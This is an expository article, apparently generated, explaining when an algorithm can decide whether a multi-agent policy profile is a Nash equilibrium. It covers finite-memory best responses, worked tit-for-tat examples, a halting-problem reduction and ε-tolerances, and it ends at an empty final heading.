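# Can a computer decide whether a multi-agent policy is a Nash equilibrium? How limits on memory settle the question

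## What does it mean to check that a policy is a Nash equilibrium?

A Nash equilibrium is a set of decision rules, one for each participant, in which no participant can gain by changing their rule while the others keep theirs. John Nash formalised the idea in 1951, and it is still the basic notion of stability in game theory, the study of decision-makers whose results depend on one another's choices. Computer scientists use it for systems whose automated parts have different owners or goals. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) gives the example of an electricity grid, where a company that runs a dam should not be able to profit by switching it on unasked and selling the power at a competitor's expense. If the grid's protocol is a Nash equilibrium, no company can gain by being the only one to depart from it.

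A given set of rules either has this property or does not, but it is less obvious whether a computer can always determine which. That depends largely on how much memory the rules can use.

### Stochastic games

In a stochastic game, several agents act, and the next state depends on the current state, their actions and chance. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2023), Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues study a game with two agents and two states. In each round, both agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 1.8 in the good state or 1.3 in the poor one.

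| | Good state | Poor state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.8 each | 0.3 each |
| Only one cooperates | −1 for the cooperator, 1.8 for the defector | −1 for the cooperator, 1.3 for the defector |
| Both defect | 0 each | 0 each |
| Next state | good if both cooperated, otherwise poor | good, whatever they did |

The poor state is a one-round "timeout". This version has no randomness, but a variant could return to the good state with probability one half. Both versions are stochastic games.

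A stochastic game consists of a set of agents, a set of states, the actions available to each agent in each state, a transition function, and a quantity for each agent to maximise. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agents' actions. Agents move simultaneously in "concurrent" games and one at a time in "turn-based" games. Researchers in multi-agent learning often call stochastic games "Markov games". A stochastic game with a single agent who sees the state is a Markov decision process (MDP).

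### Policies as machines

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen; the theoretical literature usually calls it a strategy. A profile consists of one policy for each agent. Strictly speaking, the term "Nash equilibrium" applies to a profile, not to a single policy.

A policy can conveniently be written as a small machine. Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám (2025), in *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)*, define the machine by a set of memory modes, a starting mode, an update rule that determines the next mode based on the current mode and the state, and an action rule that uses the same two inputs to select an action, possibly at random. Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, also let the update rule depend on the actions all agents have just taken.

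Tit-for-tat, the best-known policy for games of this kind, cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last action. As *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014) describes it, the machine has two modes, C and D, each named after the action it produces:

| Mode | Action | Next mode if the other cooperates | Next mode if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (start) | cooperate | C | D |
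| D | defect | C | D |

A memoryless policy has one mode, so it acts on its current observation alone. A finite-memory policy has some finite number of modes, with no limit set in advance. A bounded-memory policy has at most *k* modes, where *k* is fixed in advance. The difference between "some finite number" and "at most *k*" matters for whether a computer can decide if a policy is a Nash equilibrium.

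A policy's number of modes can differ from the number of rounds it remembers. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it has to look two rounds back. With one mode for every possible record of both agents' last two actions, it has 16 modes. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2019) shows that a standard minimisation reduces these to three, which track whether there have been zero, one, or at least two recent defections in a row.

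How much memory a policy needs also depends on how the game's state is defined. Tit-for-tat would need no memory if the state recorded the other agent's last action. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025) justifies studying only memoryless policies by noting that any finite memory can be moved into the game's state space. This makes the game larger, and Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) object in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* that the increase can be significant.

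The most general policies can have infinitely many modes. Any rule that maps histories to actions fits the machine format if each history gets its own mode, but such a machine need not have a finite description. Brice points out that no physical computer can, in general, simulate these policies perfectly, and that there is no straightforward way to write them in finitely many bits. An algorithm that checks policies needs a finite input, so the question of whether a computer can check them must specify how they are represented.

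### What the agents maximise

A play of the game gives each agent an endless sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and to compare policies one needs a single number. The discounted sum, in the form that *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* uses, is

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less, and the factor 1 − γ puts the total back on the scale of one round. The long-run average is instead the limit of (r₀ + … + r_T₋₁)/T as the number of rounds T grows (or the lower limit, if the averages never settle). Under the average, no finite stretch of play matters.

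Other payoffs depend only on what happens in the play, not on rewards. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) let each agent either win or lose a play, so an agent's expected payoff is its probability of winning. In the simplest case, an agent wins if the play ever reaches one of its goal states. Hyland and colleagues allow any goal that can be written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic with the operators "next" and "until". These can be used to define "eventually" and "always". For example, "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a grant" is an LTL goal, and so is "eventually, the play reaches a goal state". The agent's payoff is the probability that the play makes its formula true.

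### Best responses and equilibria

Write σ for a profile, σ₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except agent i, and uᵢ(σ) for agent i's expected payoff. A deviation is a change of policy by one agent while the others keep theirs. A policy τ is a best response for agent i if no deviation earns more:

uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, τ) ≥ uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, τ′) for every policy τ′ of agent i.

The profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's policy is already a best response:

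uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, τ′) for every agent i and every policy τ′ of agent i.

It is an ε-Nash equilibrium, for some tolerance ε > 0, if no deviation gains more than ε:

uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, τ′) − ε for every agent i and every policy τ′ of agent i.

Henzinger and Thejaswini compare two numbers for each agent: what it earns by keeping its policy, and the most it could earn (or come arbitrarily close to earning) by deviating. The profile passes if, for every agent, the second number exceeds the first by at most ε. In the exact version ε is zero, so the profile fails if any agent could gain even a billionth by deviating.

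Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat in the timeout game, starting in the good state. They cooperate forever and each earn 0.8 a round. If one of them instead defects in every round, it earns 1.8 once and nothing after that, because the other agent moves to mode D and stays there. With γ = 0.5, the defector's discounted payoff is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, which is more than 0.8, so the profile is not a Nash equilibrium. No deviation earns more than 0.9, so the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε of 0.1 or more.

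With γ = 0.9 the same deviation earns 0.18. Another deviation, defecting in the good state and then cooperating in the poor state to make up for it, earns 1.8 and −1 alternately, which comes to about 0.47. Neither improves on mutual tit-for-tat, but that doesn't prove mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, since there are infinitely many other deviations. When the policies have finite memory, we can add the other agents' modes to the state of the game and solve the resulting MDP. Doing so here shows that mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium exactly when γ is at least 5/9. It is also an equilibrium under the long-run average, where the two deviations earn 0 and 0.4.

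Ummels and Wojtczak prove that, in turn-based games, if no agent gains from a deterministic deviation, then no agent gains from a randomised one. The check can therefore ignore randomised deviations in these games, but the result assumes that the deviating agent has no limit on its memory.

With only one agent, σ₋ᵢ is empty and the Nash inequality means that no other policy earns more, which is the definition of an optimal policy. Checking optimality is therefore the one-agent case of checking equilibrium. If no algorithm can check optimality for some class of policies, then none can check equilibrium for a class of games that includes those one-agent cases.

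### What an algorithm can settle

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions of the same form, such as "is this number prime?" asked of every whole number. It is decidable if some algorithm answers every question in the family correctly after finitely many steps, and undecidable if no algorithm does. Undecidability is a property of the family as a whole. Each question still has a true answer, and in many cases somebody may be able to prove it.

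The standard undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose some program H always did this correctly. We could then write a program P that runs H on P's own code, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "loops". H's output about P would be wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

Although the halting problem is undecidable, a computer can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. If the program never stops, this procedure never gives an answer. A problem is semi-decidable if it has a procedure that confirms every "yes" in finitely many steps but may run forever when the answer is "no". The reverse problem, whether a program runs forever, is not semi-decidable. If it were, one could run the procedures for both problems side by side, and one of them would always finish, so the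 halting problem would be decidable.

Most undecidability proofs for games build on this one. Researchers translate any program into a game so that the answer about the game also settles whether the program stops. An algorithm for the games would then solve the halting problem. Hyland and colleagues translate from two-counter machines, for which halting is still undecidable even though they have only three kinds of instruction: add one to a counter, test whether a counter is zero and subtract one if it isn't, and stop.

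A decidable problem can still be hopelessly slow to solve. Complexity classes sort problems by how the cost grows with the size of the input:

- P: solvable in time that grows as a polynomial, such as n² or n³ for an input of size n.
- NP: solvable in polynomial time by an algorithm that may guess, or equivalently, every "yes" has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
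- EXPTIME: solvable in time 2 to the power of a polynomial.
- 2EXPTIME: solvable in time 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial.

Each class contains the ones above it. For n = 10, 2ⁿ is 1,024, while 2 to the power of 2ⁿ has 309 digits. The hardest problems in a class are called complete for it, which means that an algorithm can efficiently translate any other problem in the class into one of them. The classes are defined by the worst case, and Brice notes that people often use exponential-time algorithms in practice without trouble.

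### Checking, existence and constrained existence

Three problems about equilibria are easy to confuse. The checking problem, which Hyland and colleagues call Membership, is to decide whether a given profile is a Nash equilibrium of a given game. The plain existence problem is to decide whether a given game has any Nash equilibrium. The constrained existence problem is to decide whether a given game has a Nash equilibrium that meets a given condition on outcomes. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, and Ummels and Wojtczak, use a lower and an upper bound on each agent's payoff as the condition. Hyland and colleagues, who call the problem E-Nash, use an LTL formula that must hold with probability 1.

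Whether an equilibrium exists is often the least interesting of the three questions. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that every finite turn-based game with goals from a broad class, including LTL goals, has an equilibrium in deterministic finite-memory policies, so for those games the answer is always "yes". But the equilibrium may be a bad one. Brice describes two people who can each sign a document and who earn money only if both sign. Both signing is an equilibrium, and so is both refusing whatever the other does, since neither can gain by changing policy alone. Ummels and Wojtczak observe that an earlier algorithm for computing equilibria may return one in which every agent almost surely loses, even when the game has another in which every agent almost surely wins.

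This is why researchers study constrained existence, which is undecidable in general. That result concerns searching for a profile and does not by itself show that checking a given profile is undecidable, so anyone who cites it as a limit on verification should make clear which problem they mean.

### Where a memory limit can apply

"Finite memory" is just as ambiguous. The limit can apply to the policies in the given profile, to the deviations the profile is tested against, or to the policies considered in a search for equilibria. Whether an algorithm exists depends on which of these are limited.

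The given profile is the simplest case. It could be mutual tit-for-tat, which has two modes per agent, or two arbitrary programs whose memory grows without limit.

A limit on deviations changes what "equilibrium" means. Suppose the good state's payoffs repeat forever, with no change of state, and both agents play tit-for-two-tats. Each earns 0.8 a round. Under the long-run average, a deterministic memoryless deviation can only cooperate always, which earns 0.8, or defect always, which earns 0. Neither improves on 0.8, so the profile is an equilibrium if deviations must be deterministic and memoryless. But an agent with two modes can alternate between defecting and cooperating. The other agent never sees two defections in a row, so it never retaliates, and the deviation averages 1.3. The profile is therefore not an equilibrium if deviations may have two modes.

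Limiting the search changes which profiles are candidates, but not that test. Hyland and colleagues give a small game with two memoryless equilibria, and the second agent has no chance of reaching its goal in either. If the agents can remember a little, there is also an equilibrium in which each agent reaches its goal with probability one third.

Authors differ on whether a limit on memory also applies to deviations. When Ummels and Wojtczak restrict the search to memoryless policies, a deviating agent may still use any policy. Hyland and colleagues define equilibrium relative to each restricted class, so a deviating agent must also use a policy from that class. A "memoryless equilibrium" in one paper therefore need not be one in the other.

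## How is the check done when policies have finite memory and everyone sees the state?

The method used for the timeout game works whenever the other agents' policies have finite memory. It adds those agents' modes to the state and solves the resulting MDP. Because this MDP has finitely many states, an algorithm can calculate exactly how much a deviating agent could earn, even one with unlimited memory.

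The check requires every agent to see the state and everyone's actions. A policy may choose its actions at random, but its current mode, the state and the actions must together determine its next mode.

### The algorithm

Hyland and colleagues write the check as a short loop, which they call Algorithm 2. Given a game and a profile, it goes through the agents one at a time. For agent i, the steps are:

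1. Calculate what agent i earns if everyone keeps to the profile.
2. Fix the policies of all the other agents, and combine the game with their memory modes into an MDP in which only agent i makes decisions.
3. Solve this MDP to find agent i's best response and what it earns.
4. If the best response earns more than the amount from step 1, stop and answer "no".

If the loop finishes every agent without returning "no", it returns "yes". The check for an ε-Nash equilibrium is the same, except that step 4 returns "no" only if the gain exceeds ε. Hyland and colleagues use the loop for agents with temporal-logic goals, but it is easier to follow with discounted rewards.

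A state of the MDP in step 2 is a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the game and q lists the current mode of every other agent. For a game with 10 states and two other agents, with two and three modes, the MDP has 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 states. Suppose agent i takes action a in (s, q). The others' action rules give each combination b of their actions a probability π(b | s, q), so agent i's expected reward is

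R(s, q, a) = Σ_b π(b | s, q) · rᵢ(s, a, b).

The game then moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b), and the update rules move the others' modes to δ(q, s, a, b). The probability that the next pair is (s′, q′) is therefore

P(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = Σ_b π(b | s, q) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum includes only those b for which δ(q, s, a, b) = q′.

Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, write out this MDP for policies that remember the last K rounds. In this case, q is the record of those rounds, and each new round replaces the oldest one.

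### Solving for the best response

Write x for a pair (s, q), and v(x) for the most that agent i can earn from x onwards. It is simpler here to leave out the factor 1 − γ from the discounted sum, since it scales every policy's total equally. The values then satisfy the Bellman equations, one for each x:

v(x) = max_a [ R(x, a) + γ Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a) · v(x′) ].

In words, the most agent i can earn from x is the reward for its best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The equations have exactly one solution, v*. Any policy that always picks a maximizing action is a best response.

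A common way to solve the equations is value iteration, which starts from arbitrary numbers and applies the right-hand side again and again. The error shrinks by a factor of γ each time, but it may never reach zero, which is a problem for an exact check when two policies tie. A linear program avoids this:

minimise Σ_x v(x), subject to v(x) ≥ R(x, a) + γ Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a) · v(x′) for every x and every a.

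Any v that meets the constraints is at least as large as v* everywhere, and v* meets them too, so v* is the minimum. If the rewards, the probabilities and γ are rational, then so are the values in v*, and a computer can compare them exactly with what agent i earns now.

Step 1 adds agent i's own mode to the pair and uses the agent's action rule instead of the maximum, which gives an ordinary system of linear equations.

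For turn-based games without chance, Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, use a different construction, the "deviation game". It compares two plays, one that follows the profile and one in which a single agent departs from it. The profile is not a Nash equilibrium if that agent can get a higher payoff in the second play than in the first. The machines that describe the agents' policies may also leave some choices open, so a single check can cover infinitely many profiles, such as all the ways to implement a loosely specified protocol.

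### Tit-for-tat against itself

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. The game has a single state, so if the other agent plays tit-for-tat, the only thing the MDP has to record is that agent's mode:

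| Other agent's mode | Deviating agent's action | Reward | Other agent's next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | cooperate | 3 | C |
| C | defect | 5 | D |
| D | cooperate | 0 | C |
| D | defect | 1 | D |

The Bellman equations are

v(C) = max{3 + γv(C), 5 + γv(D)},
v(D) = max{γv(C), 1 + γv(D)}.

A deterministic memoryless policy for this MDP chooses one action for C and one for D. Play starts in C, so these policies produce only three sequences of play. The deviating agent cooperates forever, which earns 3/(1 − γ), alternates between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5/(1 − γ²), or defects forever, which earns 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

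| γ | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 9.80 | 7.33 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 7.81 | 6.5 |

Keeping to tit-for-tat earns the same as always cooperating, because the other agent never defects first. It does at least as well as alternating when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, that is, when γ ≥ 2/3, and at least as well as always defecting when γ ≥ 1/2. Mutual tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when γ ≥ 2/3. Testing only permanent defection would give a threshold of 1/2 and wrongly accept the profile at γ = 0.6. Zhu and Lin mention mutual tit-for-tat in this game as an example of an equilibrium without giving the condition on γ that it needs.

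The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the game continues for another round. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) explains that the expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − γ). Under this interpretation, mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium exactly when the agents expect to play at least three rounds.

At γ = 0.7 the solution of the Bellman equations is v(C) = 10 and v(D) = 7. It is easy to confirm that these numbers meet the four constraints of the linear program:

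- 10 ≥ 3 + 0.7 × 10 = 10
- 10 ≥ 5 + 0.7 × 7 = 9.9
- 7 ≥ 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7
- 7 ≥ 1 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.9

These four lines of arithmetic show that no deviation is profitable, even one that isn't in the table. For example, an agent could defect once, cooperate to make up for it, and then cooperate forever. This takes some memory, because the agent acts differently in mode C at different times. It earns 9.9, which is more than alternating earns but still less than 10.

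The check compares earnings only from the start of the game. Suppose one agent defects by mistake. Under tit-for-tat, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting forever. At γ = 0.7 the retaliating agent earns 9.80 from that point on, but it would earn 10 if it ignored the mistake. Mutual tit-for-tat is still a Nash equilibrium at this γ, because the mistake never happens when both agents follow it. It is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires every policy to remain a best response after every possible history. Brice and colleagues give a separate check for that stricter property.

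### Why more memory doesn't help the deviating agent

If the other agents' policies have m₁, m₂, … modes, then agent i has a deterministic best response with at most m₁ × m₂ × … modes. No policy earns more, however much memory it uses, so the check is finite.

Take any deviation, however much it remembers, and any moment in the play. Agent i has seen every state and action so far, so it can work out the others' current modes by starting from their initial modes and applying their update rules. Given the current pair x and agent i's next action a, the expected reward is R(x, a) and the probabilities of the next pair are P(x′ | x, a). Earlier history can affect which action agent i chooses, but it has no other effect on what happens next. By the Bellman equations, every action satisfies

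R(x, a) + γ Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a) · v*(x′) ≤ v*(x),

and so does any random mixture of actions. Applying this inequality in each of the first T rounds gives

E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T₋₁] + γᵀ E[v*(x_T)] ≤ v*(x₀).

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to zero while v* stays bounded, so the deviation earns at most v*(x₀) in total.

A policy that picks a maximising action in every pair turns each of these inequalities into an equality, so it earns exactly v*(x₀). To follow this policy, agent i needs to know the state and the other agents' current modes. It sees the state, and it can track the others' modes by having one mode of its own for each combination of theirs. There are m₁ × m₂ × … combinations, so that many modes are enough, which completes the proof.

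In *Should I Remember More Than You?*, Levínský, Neyman and Zelený (2020) prove a more general version that also covers the long-run average. The argument above fails for the long-run average because the last term doesn't vanish without discounting. They instead use David Blackwell's 1962 theorem that in any finite MDP, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal both for every discount factor close enough to 1 and for the long-run average. The bound on modes is therefore the same.

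It matters that the bound counts modes, because a policy may need more of them than the information it uses suggests. Levínský and colleagues give an example in which agent 1 sorts every history into one of two classes, B and C, then plays action 2 after B and action 1 after C. Agent 2 earns 1 when agent 1 plays action 2, and 0 otherwise. A history is in B only if it is one round long and agent 2 has just played 1, or three rounds long and agent 2 has just played 2. Agent 2 should therefore play 1 in the first round and 2 in the third. But it can't do this if it knows only the class of the history, because the history is in C before both rounds. Written as a machine, agent 1's policy has six modes, since it has to keep track of the round, and agent 2 can respond perfectly if it tracks which of the six agent 1 is in.

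The proof also fails if agent i can't work out the others' modes, which can happen even when it sees every state and action. Suppose the other agent secretly picks one of several finite-memory policies at random before play begins. Agent i then has to infer the choice from the other's behaviour, and Zhu and Lin show that its best response may need more than any fixed number of past rounds. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) gives numerical evidence of a similar effect. It compares single policies that have to do well against two opponents, each with one round of memory. Over 152 pairs of opponents, the best longer-memory policy never did worse than the best one-round policy and often did better.

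### Goals in temporal logic

If agent i wants to make an LTL formula true, it has to track its progress towards that goal as well as the other agents' modes. The standard way to do this is to translate the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the states of the play one by one. Each state of the automaton has a number, and the formula is true of a play if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

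Two automaton states are enough for "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a grant". State 0 means that no request is waiting, and state 1 means that one is. If every request eventually gets a grant, the automaton keeps returning to state 0, so the smallest recurring number is even. If some request waits forever, the automaton stays in state 1 from then on.

The algorithm adds the automaton's state to the pair (s, q) and solves the larger MDP in two stages. It first looks for groups of MDP states that agent i can stay inside forever while visiting every member again and again, and in which the smallest number is even. Once agent i is in such a group, it can make the formula true with probability 1. What remains is to maximise the probability of reaching one of these groups. For this, the algorithm sets v(x) = 1 inside the groups and finds the smallest non-negative solution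 of

v(x) = max_a Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a) · v(x′)

everywhere else, again with a linear program. Some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal in this larger MDP too. Agent i therefore has a best response whose number of modes is at most the product of the others' modes and the automaton's states. The automaton has to be deterministic, so that agent i always knows which state it is in.

With this step, Algorithm 2 always finishes with the right answer when the profile has finite memory. Hyland and colleagues conclude that their Membership problem is decidable for finite-memory policies. They prove the same for every other class of policies they study, though the amount of computation needed varies greatly between classes. One of these classes is "myopic" policies, whose modes depend on the states visited but not on the actions taken. A myopic deviator can follow myopic opponents without seeing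 their actions, so the product construction still works.

When Hyland and colleagues hold deviations to the same memory limit as the profile, there are finitely many deviations, so the algorithm can try them all. With temporal-logic goals, this limit can change the answer even when there is only one agent. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between visiting place A and place B, and its goal is to visit both at least once. A deterministic memoryless policy goes to the same place every time, so every such policy fails. "Always visit A" therefore passes the test, because no permitted deviation does better. A policy with two modes could succeed with certainty by visiting A and then B.

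With discounted rewards, by contrast, allowing only memoryless deviations doesn't change the result of the check if the other agents are memoryless. Each of those agents has one mode, so the product of their mode counts is 1, and some memoryless policy is a best response among all policies.

### Fewer deviations to test

Research on repeated games has produced similar bounds. Levínský and colleagues credit Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) with showing that, in a discounted repeated game, any finite automaton has a best reply with no more states than the automaton itself. Press and Dyson (2012) showed that, in games without discounting, an agent whose opponent remembers only the last n rounds can replace any policy with one that also remembers n rounds, without changing either agent's payoff. *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues,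 2026) extends this to discounted games. This result is stronger than the check needs, because it gives a short-memory equivalent for every deviation and not only for the best one.

When policies remember a fixed number of rounds, the product bound is also larger than necessary. If one opponent remembers two rounds and another remembers five, agent i needs to remember only five, because all the agents observe the same rounds. Zhu and Lin prove this for stochastic games. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses a similar lemma for AI agents whose opponents have bounded memory.

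These results allow a brute-force check that tests every deterministic policy with the required memory, but the number of policies grows quickly as memory increases. Two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma have 16 possible histories, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic policies that remember two rounds. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) gives the Bellman equation for this case, which replaces testing every policy with a calculation over the 16 histories.

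If the fixed policy reacts only to the other agent's actions, there are far fewer deviations to test. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, prove that against a policy that looks at the other agent's last n actions, some best response depends only on the deviating agent's own last n actions. That leaves 16 deterministic deviations for n = 2 and 256 for n = 3. They apply this to the donation game, in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other a larger benefit b, and payoffs are long-run averages. Write p_CD for the probability of cooperating when the other agent cooperated two rounds ago and defected in the last round, and similarly for the other cases. For n = 2, a policy keeps up full cooperation in equilibrium exactly when

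p_CC = 1, (p_CD + p_DC)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b), and p_DD ≤ 1 − c/b.

The first condition makes the policy cooperate with itself. The other two ensure that a player can't gain by alternating or always defecting, which are the only deviations that matter. For n = 3, five deviations matter: always defecting, alternating, and endlessly repeating CCD, CDD or CCDD.

Tit-for-two-tats has p_CD = p_DC = 1, so it fails the condition on alternating whatever the values of b and c. With the good-state payoffs of the timeout game (b = 1.8 and c = 1), the condition requires p_CD and p_DC to average at most about 0.72.

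A check that tests the wrong set of deviations can miss a failure of this kind. With b = 3 and c = 1, LaPorte and colleagues consider a policy with p_CC = 1, p_CD = p_DC = 0.85 and p_DD = 0. Among policies that react only to the other agent's last two actions, it is a best response to itself, and it earns 2.00 a round. But an agent that alternates between cooperating and defecting, whatever the other does, earns 2.05 against it. Alternating takes no more memory, but it depends on the agent's own last action, which those policies ignore. The condition of Glynatsi and colleagues correctly rules out the policy, because the limit on p_CD and p_DC here is about 0.83 and the policy sets both to 0.85.

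Even fewer deviations need testing in "additive" games, such as the donation game, where an agent's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on its own action and one that depends on the other agent's. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) considers policies that react only to the other agent's last action, again with long-run average payoffs. To check whether such a policy is a Nash equilibrium against itself, it is enough to test the deviations that play one action forever, so a game with three actions needs only three tests.

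This shortcut doesn't work for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which is not additive because defecting gains an agent 2 if the other cooperates but only 1 if the other defects. A forgiving version of tit-for-tat that still cooperates with probability 0.4 after a defection earns a long-run average of 3 against itself. Against this policy, always cooperating also earns 3 and always defecting earns 2.6, so neither constant policy does better. But alternating between cooperating and defecting earns 3.1, so forgiving tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium here.

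## What if a policy is an arbitrary program with no limit on its memory?

The finite-memory check needs a finite list of the other agents' modes, but a program with no limit on its memory has no such list. If policies can be programs like this, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium, and a very small game is enough to prove this.

### Turning the halting problem into a game

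The game has a single state, which repeats forever. Agent 1 chooses between A and B, and agent 2 between L and R. Agent 2 earns 0 whatever happens. Agent 1's rewards are:

| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 2 |

Suppose agent 1's policy is "always A". For any computer program M, we can write a policy for agent 2 that simulates M, one step per round. Agent 2 plays L while M is running and R in every round after M has halted.

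Agent 2 can't gain by deviating, because all its rewards are 0. If M never halts, agent 2 plays L forever and both of agent 1's actions earn 1, so agent 1 can't gain either. If M halts, B earns 2 in every round from then on, so "always B" earns more than "always A". The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when M never halts. An algorithm can construct the game and the profile from the code of M, so an algorithm for the checking problem would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

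Both agents see the state and each other's actions, nothing is random, and agent 2 simulates only one step of M per round. The only demanding requirement is unlimited memory, since M may keep writing for as long as it runs. A language-model agent with unlimited external storage could do the same. Limiting the deviating agent's memory doesn't make the problem decidable, because "always B" is a memoryless policy.

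Whether or not M halts, agent 2 behaves like a finite-memory policy. If M never halts, agent 2 acts like the memoryless policy "always L". If M halts after t steps, agent 2 acts like a machine with t + 1 modes that counts t rounds and then switches to R. Given either machine, the finite-memory check would return the right answer. But the input is a program, and no algorithm can always determine which machine matches it. Decidability therefore depends on how the input describes the policy as well as on how much memory the policy's behaviour requires.

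The proof also works when agent 2 has something at stake, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let agent 1 play tit-for-tat, and let agent 2 play tit-for-tat while M runs and cooperate unconditionally once M has halted. Both agents then cooperate forever, whether or not M halts. If γ is at least 2/3, no policy earns more against tit-for-tat than cooperating forever, so the profile is an equilibrium if M never halts. If M halts, agent 1 could earn 5 instead of 3 in every later round by defecting, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

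### What a tolerance saves

With discounting, a late halt matters little. If M halts after t steps in the game with actions A and B, switching to B gains agent 1 γᵗ in the normalised sum. For γ = 0.9, that is about 0.35 if M halts after 10 steps and about 0.00003 if it halts after 100. An algorithm that is allowed to ignore tiny gains can therefore stop simulating after finitely many steps.

The same idea works for any deterministic programs that always produce an action. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Rounds after the first T then add at most γᵀ to what a policy earns, so ignoring them changes the gain from any deviation by at most γᵀ in either direction. To tell a gain of 0 from a gain of at least 0.01, the algorithm needs 2γᵀ < 0.01. For γ = 0.9 this takes 51 rounds, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.0052 and 0.9⁵¹ about 0.0046. The algorithm answers "no" if some deviation gains more than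 0.005 over the first 51 rounds, and "yes" otherwise.

Against deterministic programs, a deviation over 51 rounds is a sequence of 51 actions. With two actions there are up to 2⁵¹ sequences, or about 2.3 quadrillion, which is finite but hardly practical. For γ = 0.99, the same precision takes 528 rounds.

The algorithm may give either answer when the true gain lies between 0 and 0.01, and it needs this leeway. Suppose B earned 1.01 against L instead of 1. Agent 1 would then gain exactly 0.01 by always playing B if M never halts, and more than 0.01 if M halts. The profile would be an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.01 if and only if M never halts, so checking against an exact threshold is undecidable even when the threshold isn't zero.

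Under the long-run average, a tolerance doesn't help. If M halts, however late, "always B" averages 2 instead of 1. The gain is therefore 1 if M halts and 0 if it doesn't, and no algorithm can always tell which, even though the two values are far apart.

### Exposing a failure and confirming an equilibrium

For discounted payoffs, an algorithm can detect every profile that isn't an equilibrium. It runs the truncated test for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops once some deviation is ahead by more than γᵀ after T rounds, because the remaining rounds can't reverse such a lead. If some deviation gains δ > 0 over the whole game, the search ends by the time 2γᵀ falls below δ. It also outputs the opening moves of a profitable deviation, which anyone can verify by running the programs.

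If the profile is an equilibrium, this search never stops. No other method can confirm every equilibrium either, because in the game with actions A and B it would also confirm that M runs forever whenever that is true, and non-halting is not semi-decidable. A proof can still be easy in particular cases. For example, if the code of M is an obvious endless loop, we can easily prove that agent 2 will never play R.

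Under the long-run average, it can also be impossible to confirm that a profile is not an equilibrium. Suppose agent 2 instead plays R while M runs and L once it has halted. If M halts, agent 1 could have gained by deviating in only finitely many rounds, which don't affect the average, so "always A" is a best response. If M never halts, agent 1 gains 1 by switching to "always B". The profile fails to be an equilibrium exactly when M runs forever, so a method that confirmed every failure would also identify every program that never halts, which is impossible. Combined with the original version of the game, this shows that no method can confirm every equilibrium or every failure.

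### A fixed last round

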